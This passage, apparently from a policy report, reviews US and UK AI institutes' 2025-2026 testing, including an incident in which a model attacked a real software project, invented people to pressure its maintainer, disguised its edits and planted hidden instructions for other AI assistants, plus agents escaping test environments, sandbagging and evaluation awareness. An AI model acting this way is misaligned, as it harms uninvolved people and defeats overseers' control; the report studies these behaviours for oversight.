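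| Science problems (FrontierScience) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 95% | 96% |

To combine such scores, CAISI (2026) adapted a method that psychologists use for exams, item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

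p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted all the results, gave the five fields equal weight and converted the abilities to a points scale. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek would solve half the time.

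By this measure DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI attributed the difference partly to its use of private tests, and said it had chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results. It also found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks, so the cost advantage it had reported for American models in September no longer held. This is good evidence that CAISI did not simply write what Lutnick wanted to hear.

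The eight-month figure is useful for safety as well as for the race. The White House had justified testing American models by saying they showed what adversaries would later have, and CAISI had now estimated the delay. If an American company blocks its model from helping with a dangerous task, an open model without effective safeguards may be able to help with the same task less than a year later.

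### Other Chinese models and a threat to publication

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. Later that month the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Kratsios and the national cyber director about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Budd (2026) asked them to let CAISI publish as much as possible. In CAISI's defence, he praised its research on DeepSeek for helping businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

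Two more assessments of Chinese models appeared in July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. It resisted every publicly known hijacking attack that testers tried. But in ten tests it never refused to help write code that exploits a software flaw, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did.

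The difference in safeguards may come partly from filters rather than the models themselves, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers but tested the American models as the public gets them, with any extra filters their developers had added. Those filters still protect the public, and CAISI pointed out that anyone who runs an open-weight model can get around its safeguards. This is also true of American open-weight models, and the White House used the same plan to encourage companies to release them.

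The second assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), appeared one week after the model's release. UK AISI and CAISI had the model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, which showed that it could break into a small, weakly defended network by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to attack.

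In these two assessments, CAISI examined what the models could do and how well they resisted misuse or attack. It did not report searching for backdoors, which the plan had named, or testing whether a model would deceive its users without being instructed to. The reports were on Chinese models and included American models' scores, including those for hacking, mainly for comparison.

### Did safety survive under another name?

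Some advocates of AI regulation welcomed the plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that several of its policies would "increase oversight and mitigate risks" and called investment in interpretability, control and robustness central to it. Partnership on AI's *Understanding the US AI Action Plan* described a significant shift from Biden's approach but noted continued support for evaluations and basic science.

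What the agencies have delivered on research supports this reading. AI Forge explicitly includes misalignment, and CAISI kept testing models and helping companies secure them. The agencies continued to work on the same technical problems after senior officials changed their vocabulary, and the change may have made it easier for them to get support.

McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House releases 'America's AI Action Plan'* (2025) described the plan's contents as "nonbinding policy goals" two days after its release. White House officials expected agencies to carry them out within six to twelve months, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). AI Forge launched within that period but still had no active projects after thirteen months. The rule on DNA screening missed the timetable.

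The spending also shows the plan's priorities. The Wilson Center reports about $1.9 billion in funding on offer for improvements to the electricity grid and $400 million for a network of automated laboratories, most of it from NSF. It mentions no comparable sum for research on interpretability or control. In January 2026 Kratsios summed up the plan for Congress in three priorities: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy and exporting American technology. GovCIO's *One Year Later* (2026) lists a chatbot platform with 1.5 million military users among the most significant programmes of the first year, but does not list AI Forge.

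Spending does not fully explain which provisions advanced, since CAISI published evaluations that cost far less than a power line. The provisions that advanced furthest were ones an agency could start with its existing staff and powers. Screening DNA orders properly requires someone to write a rule, inspect suppliers and punish violators, and no agency had publicly taken on that job by August 2026.

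The plan also did not secure CAISI's position. It had assigned CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks, but in an executive order of June 2026 Trump told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA to develop classified tests of the models' hacking abilities. Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, wrote that the White House had "veered" from the plan. CAISI's official task list changed much less. In November 2026 CAISI, by then renamed again to CAISSI, still had instructions to focus on "demonstrable risks" and to look for covert behaviour in adversaries' systems, although the instructions now used "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI".

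## Misalignment research in the renamed institutes

After dropping "safety" from its name, the UK institute published more research on misalignment than before. The US institute tested how easily attackers can turn AI agents against their users, but it published far less about what models might do without an attacker's involvement. Both institutes had dropped the word, so the renaming alone cannot explain the difference.

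### The British research agenda

In March 2025, a month after its renaming, the AI Security Institute (AISI) explained why it was funding technical solutions as well as assessing risks. AISI's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* mentions both hostile actors who misuse AI and "developers losing control of highly intelligent AI systems".

AISI followed with a full plan, *Our Research Agenda*, on 6 May. It names six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. AISI gives two slightly different criteria for choosing them. The first requires a risk to threaten either severe and widespread harm or national security, while the second requires both. Misalignment clearly meets the first, but including it under the second depends on arguing that a misaligned system endangers the nation,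 as Peter Kyle had done in Munich.

Three teams dealt with AI systems that might act against their operators' wishes. The Autonomous Systems team measured whether models could evade human control and whether they were inclined to try. The Control team studied how companies could use AI systems safely without trusting them. The Alignment team looked for ways to build systems that would not try to cause harm.

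The Alignment team starts from the premise that nobody has a reliable way to stop a sufficiently capable AI system from getting around its safeguards. It concentrated first on honesty, because a dishonest system could hide whatever makes it dangerous and an honest one could help with the rest of alignment research. Training systems to be honest is difficult because future systems may give answers too complex for people to check, and people would then not know which ones to reward.

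One proposed solution is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and point out errors in each other's arguments, and a human judge decides which was more convincing. This works only if a lie is harder to defend than the truth. A dishonest debater can quickly construct a long argument with a hidden flaw that an honest opponent may need exponentially longer to find. AISI was optimistic about solving this "obfuscated arguments" problem, though perhaps only under strict assumptions. It also wanted "asymptotic guarantees", which are proofs that a system will have some property, such as honesty, once its training has fully settled. Experiments would then have to show that real training gets close enough to that point.

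This research is about future superintelligence and does not discuss criminals or foreign states. It has little in common with the policing partnership that the government advertised in its press release about the new name.

### The Alignment Project

AISI also paid outside researchers. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which the government's grants website described as a £15 million global fund. The government announced in February 2026 that the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries.

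According to its website, AISI's Alignment Project gave grants of £50,000 to £1 million each and also offered researchers computing power and advice from AISI's staff. Its other funders include the Canadian and Australian governments' AI safety institutes, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, and philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences.

AISI gave much more grant money to misalignment research than to work on social harms. The average misalignment grant comes to about £450,000, nearly as much as Kyle's department had spent on the whole Fairness Innovation Challenge. AISI's grants for "systemic safety", meaning the safety of AI in wider society, were smaller, at up to £200,000 per project. AISI announced 20 winners in April 2025, so it cannot have spent more than £4 million on them.

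OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, and AISI tests the models of both OpenAI and Anthropic. The conflict of interest is less direct than if the funders were paying for test results, because they are paying for university research. Still, a company that expects to use AI systems to align their successors has a reason to prefer research that assumes this can work.

It is also unclear how long the money will last. In February 2026 the government said a second round was due to open. AISI now says on the programme's website that applications are closed and that it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expects to offer other academic grants.

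### Tests for self-replication and sabotage

In spring 2025 the AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests of the separate steps a model would need to copy itself to other computers and keep the copies running. RepliBench does not test the whole process. A model that cannot do one of the steps probably cannot replicate itself, but the institute does not claim that a model that can do every step could combine them.

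AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and based on two years of testing, reports that models' success rate on self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that models were still unlikely to succeed outside a controlled environment. Some models could also sandbag, or do badly in tests on purpose, when researchers told them to.

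These results concern models' abilities. American officials had called the same subject "system autonomy" before Howard Lutnick left it off his list of risks. AISI separately studied whether models would choose to replicate or sandbag by testing how they behave when nobody tells them to misbehave.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute's researchers tested four models as research assistants inside a simulated AI company. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5. Each had to help change, improve or monitor an AI model, which in some scenarios was the assistant itself. A model could try to protect itself or its values by covertly doing the job badly. Another AI system simulated the human user and the computers the assistant worked with.

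The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the type of task, whether the assistant was working on its own replacement, and whether it worked alone or with a user. They found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged some runs, but every flag in the sample that people checked was a false alarm. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused to help, especially with research that would make models less autonomous or that contributed to their own training. Such open refusals are inconvenient for safety researchers but much less dangerous than deliberately poor work passed off as good.

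A model may also behave well because it detects that it is being tested. The researchers made their scenarios more realistic by reproducing the tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant. On ordinary tasks, the best Claude model distinguished these simulations from AISI staff's real use of Claude Code only 62% of the time. The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases, or 36.3% when it reasoned before answering. The figures for the early version of Opus 4.5 were 12.7% and 17.1%.

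Souly and colleagues call their results initial evidence. A model that would sabotage research only when it predicted with high confidence that it would go undetected would have passed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an outside study of AI governance, considers this a problem for government testing in general. It cites evidence that models can detect evaluations with up to 80% accuracy, and argues that even a law requiring tests would not be enough if models can hide their capabilities. It also rates AISI's accountability as adequate and says that its published evaluations and tools provide more transparency than any voluntary regime.

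### The July 2026 incident

AISI's clearest evidence of misalignment came from a cybersecurity challenge that it ran 122 times with seven models in July 2026. It gave the models internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to prevent cyber misuse, as was its practice at the time. In 10 runs, agents took actions against real people and organisations unconnected to the test. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs.

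In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also planted hidden instructions for other developers' AI assistants. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, but conceded that several cases had come close to causing it.

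AISI shut down the test within about an hour of discovering what had happened. It admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and that it had no system for monitoring the test as it ran. Its security staff noticed the problem only because data was leaving the network in an unusual way.

The attacker was the AI agent itself, and no person had told it to deceive anyone. To the maintainer, the attack, which included prompt injection, would have looked like an ordinary one by criminals or a foreign state. A security institute that dealt only with human attackers would have had to hand over the case once it found out that the attacker was an AI.

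Whether Mythos 5 was misaligned depends on the definition. It was pursuing the goal AISI had given it, to solve the challenge, but by means nobody had intended. AISI (2026) covers such behaviour by defining alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", including whether it respects the limits it has been given. One could also say that the model had acquired a goal nobody wanted, to solve the task by any means.

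AISI then investigated why it happened. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested one possible excuse, that the model had sincerely believed the maintainer was a fictional character in the exercise. They returned to the point before Mythos 5 submitted the code and gave it an edited summary of its work so far, with as many as 16 added details indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation and separately asked it whether the attack would do harm.

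After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. False belief is therefore at most part of the explanation.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked even though they said, when asked, that the attack would cause real harm. The exception was Anthropic's Opus 5.5, possibly because it more often suspected that someone was testing its alignment. When the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

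The investigation also found what Järviniemi and colleagues call motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 often decided that the maintainer was simulated, relying on evidence that did not show this, such as a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep. All the invalid arguments the researchers identified were for this convenient conclusion. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack included any explicit thought about harm to real people.

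This matters because companies look for misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning, and they may see nothing wrong if the reasoning contains a plausible excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore want testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it believes it is in a simulation. They could not yet draw conclusions from this experiment about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often.

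### Zero Energy and the balance of output

In a separate set of simulations reported in September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported on the same model's hacking ability.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network. It had stronger defences than earlier networks and, unlike them, no deliberate weakness for models to find. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the network with a security firm and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically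 needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing, though its fastest run took just over five hours.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than planned. Even so, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

AISI files this report under "Cyber & Autonomous Systems". Combining the two subjects makes sense because the same skills are dangerous whether a criminal or the model chooses the target. But Zero Energy measures only what the models can do when asked to break in. Estimating how likely they are to attack without being asked requires the simulations reported in September.

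AISI's blog gives a rough idea of how much work the institute does on each subject. The table groups the blog's 72 listed posts from 11 March 2025 to 26 October 2026 by subject, based on their titles and summaries.

| Main subject | Posts |
|---|---|
| Misalignment, control and loss of control | 18 |
| Cyber capabilities and defence | 9 |
| Human influence and effects on society | 8 |
| Safeguards and attacks on AI systems | 6 |
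| Criminal misuse, including fraud | 3 |
| Chemistry and biology | 2 |
| Evaluation methods, software, partnerships and general reports | 26 |

More posts concern misalignment than cyber, but at least five of the 18 posts on misalignment also concern hacking, including those on the July incident. If those were counted as cyber instead, the two subjects would be about equal. The low figure for chemistry and biology is probably due to secrecy. AISI left the details of its dual-use science out of the research agenda and said that much of its work was too sensitive to publish.

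Only one of the 25 posts on the blog from February 2024 to the week before the renaming has loss of control as its main subject. AISI has grown from just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 to more than 100 now, so it was likely to publish somewhat more on every subject. But the share of posts on misalignment rose from one in 25 to one in four, which staff growth alone cannot explain.

The number of blog posts is a poor measure of spending, since a post about a partnership counts as much as one reporting a year of experiments. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute shared its results mainly with the government and AI companies until the end of 2025. Some of the growth may therefore reflect an increase in publishing rather than in research.

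### What CAISI published

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, put the American centre's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Congress had given the centre the same amount for 2024. The Alignment Project alone has distributed more than three times as much, though that money came from many funders. The US centre could call on other agencies, so its own budget understates what the American government can do.

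CAISI's published research came closest to misalignment in its tests of agent hijacking, such as those on DeepSeek's models. A hijacked agent resembles a misaligned one because it does something its user never wanted. But in these tests the harmful aim comes from outside the model, which passes by ignoring it. Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project without outside instructions, a tendency that a hijacking test would not have revealed.

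In 2025, when CAISI described its work with AISI on the security of American models, it said it had assembled scientists with expertise in machine learning and cybersecurity. AISI's agenda lists a wider range of specialists, including people from AI safety, biology and the social sciences. This difference probably affects which questions each institute thinks to ask.

CAISI's reports on Chinese models, published from September 2025 to July 2026, dealt mainly with capability, security, cost and censorship. They included no experiments like the British ones on whether a model would sabotage its users' research or attack somebody without being asked. DARPA's AI Forge programme addresses deception and unintended goals, but it still had no active projects in late August 2026.

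By November 2026 the centre, now called CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research. It may have studied misalignment in secret, as it could have done before. Outsiders know only that the US government has published little on the subject, and other researchers cannot build on any secret work.

### Did the new name matter?

Some of the British institute's work on misalignment predates its renaming. RepliBench came out within three months of the change, so AISI must have started it earlier. In August 2024 the institute had also announced research on how developers could show that advanced systems would stay under control. Its research agenda still changed, as bias left the remit, criminal misuse got its own team, and misalignment became one of the institute's largest subjects.

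Critics such as the Center for AI Policy had feared the opposite. As late as November 2025, Rachovitsa described both institutes as dealing only with external threats and malicious actors, but that month AISI published its first results on whether Claude models would sabotage research. Rachovitsa's description fits CAISI's publications much better than AISI's.

Some advocates of AI safety would say that the language of security protected the research, which is plausible. AISI's research agenda repeats Kyle's argument that security helps AI to spread, which suits a government focused on growth. AISI also works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, and American companies kept giving it access to their models while the US government was hostile to the word "safety". After the July incident, the institute could present even a model's misalignment as part of its job, calling it "precisely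 the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover".

But none of this shows that the research would have suffered under the old name. Kyle never said he was protecting it, and the government had already promised the institute long-term funding in 2023. In the US, CAISI's published work left the subject out despite the softer vocabulary. The subject fared better at DARPA, where the White House justified the research by the military's need for reliable AI. That is some evidence that the strategy works, although a research guide and a list of universities are not yet research results.

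The worry that a security institute will favor risks involving an attacker has more basis. AISI's misalignment tests mostly look for sabotage, deception and unsanctioned hacking, in which the AI system behaves like a disloyal employee or an intruder. Less dramatic kinds of misalignment get less attention. For example, a model that tells users what they want to hear may do a great deal of damage without deceiving its operator or attacking anyone. AISI studied this kind of flattery in April 2026, but as part of its work on human influence.

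It is hard to know how much the new name has influenced the institutes' choice of research. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI had concentrated on deception and escape long before 2025, because those behaviours could do the most harm. The Alignment team's work on honesty does not involve an attacker. The focus on attackers also helped in July 2026, since an institute without a serious hacking test would probably not have discovered what Mythos 5 would do.

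Government steering of research is easier to see in the US, because Lutnick explicitly asked CAISI to look for covert behaviour only in adversaries' systems. A small budget forces any laboratory to choose what it studies, but it does not explain why CAISI measured censorship and prices rather than deception. Lutnick's instructions explain that choice better than CAISI's new name, which does not include the word "security".

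Measuring the effect of the British name would require a second AISI with the same ministers, staff and money that was still called a safety institute. The closest real cases are Canada and Australia, whose institutes kept "safety" in their names and helped pay for the Alignment Project. Governments can therefore fund such research under the old name, but these cases are little evidence of what Britain would have done without the change, because its renamed institute led the fund.

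## US testing of frontier models in 2026

At the start of 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was the US government's main tester of frontier models. By December it had been renamed, had no permanent director, and had stopped publishing its findings on new American models. President Trump had also assigned the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models are good enough at hacking to need special treatment.

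### April: a hacking model and a four-day director

In April, Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of its skill at hacking. The company gave access to a limited group of companies and organisations to look for security flaws (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later reviewed the public evidence and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

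CAISI was changing directors at the time. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, was reportedly pushed out after four days, and Chris Fall replaced him, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Earlier in the year, the administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because it would not let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". This may have counted against Burns, but the reports do not establish why he left.

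Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also began to share control of the centre that spring, inviting Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage it with him. This became public only in October, when Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information.

### May: five companies under agreement

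On 5 May, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after release. A spokesperson told Axios that the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued in updated form, so CAISI had agreements with five companies.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards so testers could measure what a model could do rather than how often it refused. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

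In 2024, NIST announced agreements on "AI safety research". The title of the 2026 announcement refers to "national security testing", and the announcement does not contain the word "safety". The testing arrangement changed much less, since companies still volunteered their models and could release them whatever the testers found.

### June: Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after postponing it. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) says the order's text was almost the same as a draft Politico published on 22 May. An even earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days with each model before release.

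The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a system that works like this:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose a threshold.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on exceeds the threshold.
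3. The director of the NSA decides. If the answer is yes, the model becomes a "covered frontier model".
4. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose these partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

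Under the order, the 30 days run up to a model's release to trusted partners, so the government could have the model for considerably longer than that before the public gets it. Many press accounts instead described the 30 days as a period before public release.

Developers take part voluntarily, and nothing in this section of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A company that never asks about its model faces no penalty under the order, but it may have trouble knowing whether it should ask, because the benchmark is classified and the agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

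The order does not mention CAISI. The three lead agencies must consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, and several other offices about the system, but the NSA director does not have to consult Commerce before designating a model. Less than a year earlier, the White House had made CAISI central to testing in its AI Action Plan.

### A test of hacking and nothing else

The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen would not become a covered frontier model unless it was also very good at hacking. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements, but the early access for trusted partners would not apply.

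The order also doesn't cover misalignment, because the benchmark measures a model's capabilities and not its tendencies. The NSA could designate a model that is excellent at hacking but attacks only when told to, and leave out one that is slightly worse at hacking but sometimes attacks strangers without being asked.

The order's section on crime has the same gap. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into computers, including people who employ AI agents to do it. This treats the agent as a tool of someone who intends the break-in. That description hardly fits what happened that summer, when several companies' agents broke into other people's systems during tests without their operators intending it.

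The order's narrow scope is defensible. Mythos had just made the danger of hacking obvious, the NSA knows a great deal about hacking, and success is easy to measure because an intruder either gets in or does not. The rest of the order is about defence, which is useful whatever one thinks about misalignment. It sets up a clearinghouse to find and repair software flaws, and directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

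### The order to stop publishing

A week later, on 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the new order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the report, the officials were increasingly worried that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would keep testing models and sharing its results inside the government.

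The report also described a struggle over who should do the testing. The executive order was a victory for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Cairncross. Some officials complained that it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios. He accepted that the NSA's expertise was needed and that foreign states might steal American models or poison their training data. But he argued that open findings help later researchers and that the NSA and CAISI could work together. He also pointed out that leading AI companies already had outside groups probe their models for weaknesses.

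Some work continued during the halt. CAISI published two assessments of Chinese models in July. In the autumn, NIST invited comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring how much help a model gives its user. It also released practices for responding to incidents during training and evaluation. Scale AI, which builds tests for AI systems, published a chemistry benchmark it had developed with CAISI.

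FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions on chemistry that could serve good or bad purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best model reached about 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. Researchers had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

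The centre still published its methods, and a private partner published results, but the government no longer gave its own account of how new American models had performed.

### Export controls and a bill in Congress

On 12 June, ten days after Trump disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the result is licensing in practice.

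The disclaimer did not prevent any of this, because it covers only the order's section on frontier models and does not limit the government's powers under other laws. A company deciding whether to join the voluntary framework now had to consider that officials might use compulsory powers if it stayed out, or if they disliked what they found.

On 25 June, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write CAISI into law. The bill would also change "Standards" in the centre's name to "Security", making it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

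The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress had provided for 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte considered even this "insufficient". He proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

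A law would have made it harder for the administration to give the centre's work to other agencies. Congress would have had to appropriate any money the law authorised separately, however, and in November the centre still had $10 million a year.

### Agents that left their tests

Between July and October, AI companies disclosed cases in which their own agents had attacked or entered systems unrelated to their tasks. Anthropic reported four in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that OpenAI and Meta disclosed tests in which their models had also gone beyond the test environment. The UK institute had a similar incident in July with models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

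On 9 October, Anthropic described further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

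These incidents differ from the dangers in Executive Order 14409 because no criminal or foreign state directed the agents. They also did not involve a superintelligence escaping. Most happened in tests, where developers may have removed safeguards and told the agent to hack something. An agent that misjudges the limits of a test is easier to correct than one with lasting aims of its own. But the incidents were public, involved several companies and had real victims. Lutnick had asked the centre in 2025 to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, and by September 2026 agents exceeding their instructions were one of them.

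The companies' warnings also became more urgent. In September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that developers had to pace the frontier, or slow their most advanced work to give safety research time to catch up. On 29 September, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

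### The September accord

That same day, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chip designer Nvidia. Microsoft, which had agreed to government testing in May, did not sign.

The text fits on one page, with the signatures on another. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of it. It asks each company that trains and deploys frontier models to set up four layers of control:

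- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that someone fixes the problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same check;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. They said it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into laws or regulations.

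The accord briefly addresses misalignment. Its first layer covers "alignment" and requires companies to ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways". This requirement applies even if nobody misuses the model. It goes further than the AI Action Plan of 2025, which never used "alignment" in this sense.

But the sentence ties alignment monitoring to "areas like" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. A company could read it as a request to watch for misaligned behaviour only in those fields. None of the commitments mentions deception, sabotage of research or loss of control, and the accord does not specify how a company should measure alignment. A model that flattered its users or hid its mistakes from its developers might pass all four layers.

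The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised its "tremendous self-policing". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin, who helped negotiate security agreements with companies at the Treasury, judges the accord by the legal standard for those agreements, which must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord says that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls. Martin says a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody can show that a company has broken such a promise. Even the voluntary commitments that Biden obtained in 2023 were more detailed.

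Martin is slightly too harsh about the wording. The accord ends with a statement that each company is "committed to doing this", which journalists and employees can hold against a company that never appoints an auditor. His point about money is stronger. Companies compete on what their models can do, and Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025. The accord does nothing to make spending on safety as profitable as spending on capability.

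Others were more favourable. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the pact in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves questions open. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the pact needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. The signatories and officials also disagreed. Amodei told reporters that the pact was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

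The government has no role in any of the four layers. The accord could have named the government's own laboratory, which had already completed more than 40 evaluations, as an evaluator. The table compares the accord with the two earlier arrangements.

| | May agreements | Executive Order 14409 | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Capabilities and risks related to national security | Cyber capabilities | Capabilities and alignment, with cyber, biological and chemical threats as examples; unintended hacking |
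| Who checks | CAISI, with other agencies | NSA, Treasury and CISA | The company, an outside auditor and the company's board |
| Who learns the results | The developer and the government | The government, and developers "as appropriate" | The company's board |
| Penalty for staying out | None | None | None |

Misalignment appears by name only in the arrangement where companies oversee themselves.

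### "Super Intelligence" and CAISSI

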